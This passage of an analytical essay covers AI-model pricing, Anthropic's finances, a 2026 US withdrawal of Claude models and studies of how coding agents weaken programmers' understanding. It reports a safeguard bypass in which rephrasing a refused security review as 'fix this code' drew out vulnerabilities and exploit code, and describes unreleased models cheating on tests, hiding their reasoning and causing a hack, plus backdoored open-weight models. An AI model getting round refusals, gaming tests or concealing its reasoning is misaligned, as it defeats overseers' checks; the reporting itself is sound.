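The 85% therefore almost certainly measures what remains after the cost of serving customers, with training left out. All compute and infrastructure together cost $8.945 billion in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting that whole amount gives a margin of 45%, and subtracting every operating cost gives about −4%. (Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of compute for research and development. That exceeds the company's entire compute expense, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.)

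The 85% figure is too generous for judging whether prices can last, because a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old has to keep training new ones. If it stopped, its margin would look very good for a few months, but then its customers would start to leave for competitors' newer models.

Even counting training costs, the remaining subsidy is small. In the third quarter, Anthropic would have eliminated its operating loss by charging about 3% more, if customers had used the same amount. This is an average across all its products, so some customers may still be subsidized.

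Subscribers are the most likely candidates. About 80% of first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use, so the average mostly reflects those sales. Subscriptions could be much less profitable, but outsiders can't check because, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, the filing includes neither token volumes nor costs per token.

A provider can still make money on a subscriber whose usage would cost far more than the fee at list prices. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and a subscriber uses tokens with a list price of $1,000. If serving them costs 15% of the list price, the same share that serving takes of Anthropic's revenue overall, the provider spends $150. It loses money on serving this subscriber only if their usage passes about $1,330 a month at list prices. It can then lower the usage cap, which raises the price per token for heavy users even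 though the fee stays the same.

Much less is known about OpenAI. The news aggregator TensorFeed reported that OpenAI had a deeply negative operating margin and about half of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. But the same page put Anthropic's second-quarter profit at $559 million, and the filing later showed $974 million, so its figures for OpenAI may be far off too. A negative operating margin also doesn't show whether OpenAI loses money on customers' requests or on training. If OpenAI is selling below cost, it could raise its prices, which currently help keep Anthropic's down.

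### What the compute contracts do to prices

Anthropic has promised to pay about $895 billion in the coming years, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. It will incur about $448 billion of this before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. To match its best quarter, when it earned $2.08 per dollar of compute, the company would need almost $220 billion in revenue a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

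Anthropic has to pay for most of these commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that 70% of that sum is non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months' revenue.

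These costs won't necessarily raise prices. A seller's costs don't make its customers willing to pay more, and fixed costs can push prices down. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic, which typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, to an airline that leases its aircraft and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. An airline sells empty seats cheaply because any fare above the cost of carrying one more passenger is better than none. An AI company with idle computers has the same reason to cut its prices, and Anthropic lists having to do so among its risks.

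The contracts push prices up when demand instead exceeds the capacity a company has reserved. The company then has to buy more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Fortune (2026) had warned in August that short-term leases can bring cost spikes and scarce supply.

A long slump would be more dangerous for customers than either. If revenue stopped growing, a company with these commitments might cut its prices for a while, fail to cover its costs, and then drop products or merge with a rival. Customers would then have fewer sellers to choose from.

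### How far a seller could raise its prices

The most a seller can charge depends on the customer's alternatives. The customer could pay to switch to a rival model and use it, or hire an engineer, and will choose whichever is cheaper. For some work, the customer could also decide not to do it.

In the previous section's formula, an accepted change costs $(c + r)/p$: the token cost plus the review cost of an attempt, divided by its chance of passing. If the customer's cheapest alternative costs $A$ per accepted change, the seller can raise $c$ until the two are equal:

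$$c_{\max} = pA - r$$

In the earlier example, an attempt costs $5 in tokens and $40 in review, half of the attempts pass, and an engineer would charge $480. If the engineer is the only alternative, $c_{\max}$ is 0.5 × $480 − $40 = $200, so the seller could raise its price 40-fold before the engineer became cheaper. The result is the same if the customer tries the agent only once and gives the task to the engineer when it fails.

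In this example, whose numbers are also invented, a rival open-weight model costs $1 per attempt and passes review 40% of the time. Each review still costs $40, so an accepted change costs ($1 + $40) / 0.4 = $102.50. Switching costs, spread over all the changes the customer will make, add $7.50 per change, for a total of $110. The leading seller can then charge at most $15 per attempt.

| Situation | Cheapest alternative, per accepted change | Highest price per attempt |
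|---|---|---|
| Rival passes 40% of the time | $110 (rival) | $15 |
| Rival falls behind and passes 20% | $212.50 (rival) | $66 |
| No usable rival | $480 (engineer) | $200 |
| Rival passes 40%, engineers cost twice as much | $210 (rival) | $25 |
| No usable rival, engineers cost twice as much | $960 (engineer) | $400 |

The limit depends far more on the rival model than on the engineer. If the rival's success rate halves while its price stays the same, the limit more than quadruples. The limit also rises when engineers cost more, even if the customer would never hire one to write the code, because the weaker rival fails more often and each failure takes up a reviewer's time.

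Automatic testing would make the market more competitive for the same reason. If reliable tests replaced the reviewer, a failed attempt by the cheap model would cost only $1, and the limit in the first row would fall from $15 to $5. But many old systems don't have tests that catch the failures.

The most a seller can charge also depends on how well the customer understands its own code. Suppose nobody at the firm knows the system any more, and an engineer needs 12 hours for the change instead of four. The seller could then charge $680 per attempt instead of $200, if it had no usable rival.

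Real sellers will usually stay well below these limits. They publish one price list, so if they charged as much as a bank with no alternative would pay, they would lose customers who have one. Individual contracts weaken this protection because they let a seller charge each large customer based on its alternatives.

### How strong the alternatives are

Open-weight models are the most dependable limit on prices, since no single company can withdraw them or raise what every host charges. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and medium cost in November 2025, while closed models had the highest scores. They estimated that open-weight models generally trail the best closed models by a few months to a year.

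In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its open-weight reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models came from market power, not cost. That goes too far, because the two models may have cost very different amounts to run. DeepSeek's design uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. R1's effect on the market was brief, and one quarter later, by Du's count, reasoning models again cost 23 times as much as others. R1 had lowered the price of an existing capability, but customers then paid a premium for the next one.

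A low token price also doesn't guarantee a low price per task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), written for investors, estimates that a typical business task costs $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the model that has the cheapest tokens. The cheaper model fails more often, and people have to spend time on each failure. If the estimate is right, Anthropic could charge over $3 more for such a task and still be less expensive than that model. Competition from a model of similar quality would keep the increase much smaller.

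Several such rivals exist. Du measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from a market with two equal sellers to one with five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest sellers still had 81% between them.

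Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that economies of scale and scope may lead to fewer sellers of AI models. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the largest seller can spread that cost over the most users. Hobart expects the market to have several large companies, because industries that need a lot of capital tend to support more than one, as cloud computing supports three. But making large airliners also takes a lot of capital, and that market has two main manufacturers. Market shares so far fit Hobart's view better, though investors in those years were willing to fund almost any serious competitor.

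Shares can shift this quickly only if customers can switch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is indirect evidence of switching, since growth can slow for other reasons, such as less work over the summer. But it fits a business that gets most of its revenue from customers who can leave at will.

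Sellers have good reason to make it harder for customers to switch. Anthropic offers lower token prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Forrester expects that Anthropic may also buy companies whose products businesses already use, build Claude into those products and block other models. A customer would then have to replace the whole product to change the model. Before signing a long contract, a firm should compare the discount with the price rise the contract would let the seller impose afterwards.

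Switching sellers protects customers when one seller raises its prices, but it helps much less in a general shortage of compute. Rivals, including the companies that host open-weight models, need the same kinds of chips and would also have to charge more. If a shortage tripled everyone's prices, better algorithms alone would bring today's capability back to today's price in about a year, at the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. But a customer who always needs the newest model would have to keep paying more until new data centres opened.

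## Who could lose access, whatever they can pay

Competition between sellers limits prices, but it doesn't guarantee that a customer can buy at all. A government can forbid the sale, and a laboratory can keep its best model for itself. Suppliers also ban customers, cap use, retire old models and have outages. The most abrupt loss of access so far came in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models three days after their release.

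### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, the model refused to review some code for security issues, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. It pointed out several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

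On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under US law, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model before.

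There was a case for acting quickly. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from the same abilities. If the bypass had unlocked those abilities, attackers could have used them immediately, and a later ban would not have undone the damage.

The published evidence suggests that this bypass added very little to what other models could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of those models were on sale to the public, so others could check it. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real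 risk to justify it". Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers suspected a grudge behind the order, because the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

On 26 June the government let named organisations back onto Mythos 5, and Tech Policy Press reports that the permission extended to their foreign employees. Everyone else waited until 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Finding a security hole to repair it looks much like finding one to attack it, so this kind of safeguard especially hinders maintenance.

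At the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A CNBC report reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the administration had begun to choose which companies get new models early, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. The administration has since completed a written framework but hasn't published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A hospital in Leeds therefore can't find out in advance whether it will be allowed to use the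 next model.

### What happened to the customers

Customers lost access to the models for 19 days. According to CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been studying, testing or piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among technology and security firms. McCann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that businesses in Europe and Asia had no recourse.

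These accounts describe interrupted trials rather than failed systems. Anthropic's other models remained available, and teams whose software could call more than one model could switch to Opus 4.8 (cloudmagazin, 2026). Nobody had had time to build much on a model that was three days old. Even in August, Fable 5 made up only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools, according to data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 firms, cited by TMTPost (2026).

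The withdrawal was therefore a mild test of dependence. The same legal tool might allow an order against a model that companies had used for a year, or against all of one supplier's models, which would do far more harm. Marc Warner, who heads the AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of an American cut-off until that weekend. Fortune also reported that 43% of European executives still put cost and performance ahead of such concerns when choosing a system.

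### Models that laboratories keep for themselves

A laboratory can also decide not to sell. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to 40 companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them, according to S&P Global. In May, Japan's three largest banks were set to get access next, according to the OECD's *Japanese Megabanks to Access Anthropic's Mythos AI, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

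Such a staged release makes sense because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Smaller banks also benefit when a large bank reports a flaw in software they all use. But nobody searches the smaller banks' own code with the tool, so that code will still have its flaws when the tool, or a rival's equivalent, becomes widely available.

Some people at the laboratories now want to go further and never release the strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Training rewards models for passing tests, so they become better at cheating on them.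 Researchers also used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or misstate it. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills's own reporting supports this, since unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Keeping models internal would protect the public from customers who misuse them, but much less from models that their developers can't control.

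Such a policy would be gentler than a withdrawal because it would take nothing away from customers, but it would widen the gap between the laboratories and everyone else. The laboratories could build and repair software with tools that no customer could buy, and then sell the results. Mills reports one proposal to offer outside access only through finished products. Under that proposal, the laboratory would choose what work its best model does for others.

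### Bans, caps, retirements and outages

Suppliers and governments also exclude particular customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, so a subsidiary in Singapore could lose Claude because of who owns it. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic is contesting the label in court. In this case the customer imposed the ban, and the department's engineers had no say in it.

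Usage limits are more like a price rise. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week. After that, Anthropic planned to charge for it through separate credits (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). A company can buy the credits, but a volunteer with no budget loses access to the model. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so an organisation whose confidentiality rules forbid this can't use the model at any price.

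AI companies usually give notice before retiring a model, but not always. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT overnight, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days because many users complained. A company that has built a product on a retired model has work to do even if the replacement is better, because instructions tuned to one model can give different results with another.

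Outages are shorter but come without warning, and they can hit several suppliers together. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. A shop whose website went down that morning may also have lost its coding agent. Having a second AI supplier doesn't help in such an outage if both suppliers depend on the same network company.

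### Restrictions on open-weight models

None of these cut-offs can affect an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some American politicians want to restrict them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that large companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. They call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

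The worry is reasonable because a developer could train a model to slip a weakness into code under rare conditions that ordinary testing might never reproduce. Running the model on one's own computers keeps data away from the developer but doesn't remove such a flaw. The chairs' proposal is also narrower than a general ban, since it would leave volunteers and most private firms free to choose.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would hurt contractors and operators of power grids or water systems, who maintain some of the software that society most needs to keep working. If the government again withdrew a leading American model, they could not switch to the strongest open-weight alternatives, which are Chinese. Building up American open models before imposing a ban would avoid this problem.

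A wider ban would be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (its parameters), so controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Hosting companies are a likely chokepoint, and most small users depend on them because they don't own machines that can run the models.

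### Running a model yourself

The main hardware requirement is memory. A model with $N$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bits, takes up about

$$\frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory at some cost in quality.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
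| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The smaller model fits on a good laptop, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running it on one in November. DeepSeek R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs a server with, for example, eight data-centre chips of 141 GB each. The remaining memory holds the text that users' agents are working on.

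If such a server rents for $3 per chip per hour, an assumed price that would rise in a shortage, it costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The average Claude Code bill is about $2,400 per developer per year, so a firm would need nearly 90 developers for the server to cost no more than the subscription. Renting the server only in an emergency is much cheaper. Ten hours on each of the 12 working days of the June withdrawal would have cost about $2,900. A firm with five developers would do better to buy the same model by the token from a hosting company, and could change hosts if one failed.

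The open-weight model will also be less capable. If the length of task that agents can complete cheaply doubles every three months, as in the reply to Ord, a model six months behind the leading ones can handle tasks a quarter as long. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag by up to a year, which would make the tasks a sixteenth as long. Models that run on a laptop are further behind.

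Self-hosting protects routine upkeep fairly well, but not the hardest repairs. In the earlier example, using the weaker open-weight model raised the cost of an accepted change only from $90 to $102.50, which most firms could tolerate for a few weeks. A change that the weaker model can't make at all goes back to an engineer, at $480, and an organisation without engineers has no other way to make it.

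### Who is most exposed

Large firms are better protected against losing access because they are more likely to have a second supplier, staff who can run a server, and priority access. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 41% of large companies in the EU used some form of AI in 2024, compared with 11% of small ones. A firm that doesn't use agents loses nothing when access is cut off, so for now small firms are mostly just missing the benefits. Their risk grows as more of them adopt agents, because a firm of 12 people that does so may never hire the engineer it would need without them.

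Public bodies outside the United States can often pay for access, but an American order can exclude them as foreigners. Fortune found few credible European alternatives, and France's Mistral still trails the leading American laboratories. Confidentiality and procurement rules may also keep a hospital or a tax office from switching to whatever model is available at the time.

Volunteer maintainers are freer to switch because no procurement office chooses their tools. But they have no contract to enforce and may have only a laptop to fall back on. Lists of trusted partners favour organisations that a laboratory or government already knows, so someone who maintains a small library in the evenings is easy to overlook, even if thousands of companies use it.

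Many people in poorer countries do not yet have the access that others fear losing. Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, while India used it about a quarter as much as expected and Nigeria a fifth.

Losing access to agents raises costs less where wages are lower. If an engineer costs $20 an hour instead of $120, the accepted change in the example costs about $23 with an agent and $80 by hand, or three and a half times as much. In the richer country, doing it by hand costs more than five times as much. The rented server costs $24 an hour in both places, more than the $20 engineer, so the cheapest protection against losing access for a small firm in Lagos is a programmer who still knows the code.

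## How people come to understand software, and how delegation weakens it

A programmer can stand in for an agent only if they know the code well enough to change it. Programmers have mostly gained that knowledge by writing code themselves, as they designed a program, watched it fail, found out why and fixed it. A coding agent now does much of this work, so an engineer can end up with a finished program that they know little about.

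### Why documents are not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this knowledge is the main product of programming, and that the program's text and documentation are secondary. He called the knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity in this sense can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

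The programmers of a payroll system, for example, know which business rule each part of the code implements. They can explain why the code calculates overtime before pension contributions. When the company introduces a new kind of bonus, they can see whether it resembles overtime or ordinary salary, and so where it belongs in the program.

Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B received the full program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. But in several major cases, when group B proposed ways to add the new features, it ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. It proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity.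 Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur called a program dead when the team that holds its theory has dissolved. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years. People discover that it is dead when they need to change it and nobody knows how to do so properly. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding the theory, and Naur thought the team would often do better to write a new program.

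The compiler story shows that good documents failed to convey the theory to one capable team, since group B overlooked facilities that the documents described. It doesn't prove Naur's stronger claim that documents never can. Naur also argues from principle that changing a program well requires recognising how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can write rules for this, any more than for recognising a face. But computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing the rules, so his argument is a better reason to doubt that manuals can convey the theory than to doubt that machines can learn it.

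*Holding A Theory*, codepoetics's reply to Naur, argues that the code itself passes on part of the theory. Language models are extremely good at following traces of the theory in a codebase, but they lack the theory itself and tend to extend programs in odd ways, much as Naur's Group B did.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, has built on Naur's idea to describe what AI does to software teams. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) distinguishes three problems that teams easily confuse. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes more expensive. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own system. Intent debt is the loss of the recorded reasons why the system was built as it was.

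A team of students on Storey's entrepreneurship course had all three kinds of debt. They built a product quickly, but by the eighth week even simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, and their code may well have been messy. But Storey found that none of them could explain how the parts were meant to work together, which is cognitive debt. They had also never written down the reasons for their decisions, which is intent debt. Storey concluded that these two had grown faster than the technical debt and brought the project to a halt.

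The three are worth keeping apart because each needs a different repair. The online shop, for example, gives members free delivery, except abroad. If programmers have copied that rule into four places, an agent can merge the copies in minutes. If nobody on the team knows how the rule works, someone can study the code for a day. But if nobody recorded why members abroad are excluded, the team can't tell from the code whether the reason was a customs charge that has since been abolished or a contract that is still in force. Storey advises recording reasons when the team makes the decision, because they may be impossible to recover later.

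AI can therefore make a codebase tidier even as the team understands less of it. Agents are good at restructuring code and writing tests, which both reduce technical debt, but they also produce code faster than people can read it. The debts then increase one another. If nobody has recorded the reasons behind the code, new engineers misunderstand the system and make poor changes, which leave the code harder for the next person to understand.

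One student team is only an illustration, and student projects were failing in the eighth week long before AI. In a follow-up post, Storey responds to Michael Würsch and other readers, who argue that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline and that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but says AI has made it so easy to add to a system that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back. Experiments can at least test the first step of Storey's account, that people understand less of what they produce with AI.

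### Learning a new library

In a project for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. Each followed a short tutorial and coded two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone knew a quiz would follow.

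In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), engineers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which the paper suggests is how they learned to debug.

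Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | under 40% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | under 40% |
| Relied on it to fix and check their code | 4 | under 40% |
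| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, behind those who handed all the work to the AI. This suggests that learning need not take much longer. But participants chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen the methods that went with higher scores. The newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that one of the high-scoring patterns included only two people. It adds that the quiz didn't test writing code, the skill that AI helps with most, and that a 35-minute tutorial is a poor proxy for how people form a skill.

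The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, noticed that half of the AI group had spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. The other AI users were 25% faster than the control group. The retypers scored as badly as the people who pasted the code, so typing it evidently taught them nothing extra.

Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. The AI group's score was about three-quarters of the other group's. If learning added up across tasks, AI users would need to complete a third more tasks to catch up, which they could do if each task took a quarter less time. But learning may not add up like this, because an engineer who half understands two libraries may be unable to debug a program that uses either.

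The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, which was already old. A better model would probably have made the AI group faster, but it would also have left them fewer errors to learn from. Anthropic expects coding agents to reduce learning more than this assistant did.

### Understanding code you have just produced

Maintaining a program also requires knowledge of that program, which is different from knowing a library. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, is the broadest test of this knowledge. Its 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and another without it, in varying order, and had up to 75 minutes per task. The tasks included building a gift-list program and adding features to the game Snake. An AI model then wrote questions about each person's own code, and the researchers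 discarded the trivial ones. Participants could look at their code while answering but had no other help.

The median task was 84% complete with AI and 35% complete without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, the estimated odds ratio was 0.58, meaning that AI cut the odds of a correct answer by 42%. For someone with a 90% chance of answering correctly, that would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1, or an 84% chance. The average drop was about six percentage points, and the programs written with AI did more than twice as much.

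The loss was larger where AI did more of the work. Master's students writing a set of tests from scratch with AI typically completed the whole task but answered only 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those without AI. Only a dozen students had that task, so the exact figures mean little. For bachelor's students the difference was small, 82% with AI and 85% without.

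Answering questions about a program differs from repairing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one small Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third that they did not write. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. They had told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would examine the code unusually closely.

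| Program | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, and searching the resulting code for errors took only half a minute longer. But they missed one error in five, compared with about one in nine in the code they had written alone. Participants who used mostly the chatbot's lines and copied the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error.

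Memory explains some of this difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. These memories fade, so the advantage of having written the code might be much smaller after six months. It might also last, if people forget the lines but remember the design. Oertel and colleagues tested people in the same session, so they can't tell which would happen.

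Both experiments gave people a chatbot or an assistant inside a code editor. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that edited files directly, which is closer to current practice. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used the agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

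The agent's users finished sooner and with more accurate results, but scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Those seven still scored below the chatbot group's average, and they had also known more about web programming to begin with. Asking the agent to explain the code didn't seem to help either, since the six students who tried it averaged 64%. This is hard to reconcile with the high scores of the people who asked questions in Anthropic's study, but both groups are too small to show whether asking for explanations helps.

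All the students then had to extend their game using only the snippet chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from more complete code. After adjusting for that head start, they did worse, so their weaker understanding hindered them.

A much smaller study, *ChatGPT* (2026), found something similar among people changing unfamiliar code. Two participants with only a medium understanding of the code succeeded with AI, while all three at that level without AI failed. An engineer with an agent can apparently make changes they don't fully understand, but may struggle to make them when the agent is unavailable.

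Some experiments found no loss of understanding. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students six pieces of Java code to read, three of them with help from Google's Gemini. The AI made no detectable difference to their answers on a quiz afterwards. But the pieces were at most about 70 lines long, the code stayed visible during the quiz, and most scores were close to the maximum, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The students also only read code, and the other experiments suggest that the loss occurs when people delegate the writing.

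White and colleagues found that the students' task took more attention with AI, although the students did not rate it as any harder. The students wore a small vibrating motor and pressed a button whenever it buzzed, and a slower response meant that the main task was taking more attention. Responses were 11% slower with AI. If people in general can't feel this extra effort, they are poor judges of whether AI is making code easier for them to understand.

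### What the experiments leave out

These experiments lasted hours at most, and professional developers were a minority in most of them. One person can also understand an entire program of a few hundred lines, but not a bank's entire payment system. Several participants in Oertel and colleagues' study thought the difference would grow with the size of the task.

Today's agents also do far more of the work than the tools in these experiments. Someone who pastes code from a chatbot still has to choose it, place it and fix what doesn't fit. When an agent works for a day and an engineer only glances at the result, the code is closer to the program that Oertel and colleagues' participants had never seen. Participants took 2.7 times as long to find errors in that program as in code they had written themselves, compared with 1.3 times as long for code written with the chatbot. An earlier example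 in this reference assumed that a change takes an engineer three times as long when nobody knows the system. The 2.7 figure is close to that, but it comes from very small programs.

Surveys suggest that working developers are already moving away from writing code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. Overall, 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and many had shifted to checking it.

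Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 at work. Of those surveyed, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, and many developers could have said the same in 2015 about code copied from a web forum.

Their more useful finding is that developers understood code if they had written it or if it followed conventions that their team shared. Seniority made little difference. A developer who knows that every data check in a project has the same form and sits in the same folder can understand a new one without having written it. Conventions could therefore provide some of the understanding that people used to gain by writing code, provided that both the team and its agents follow them.

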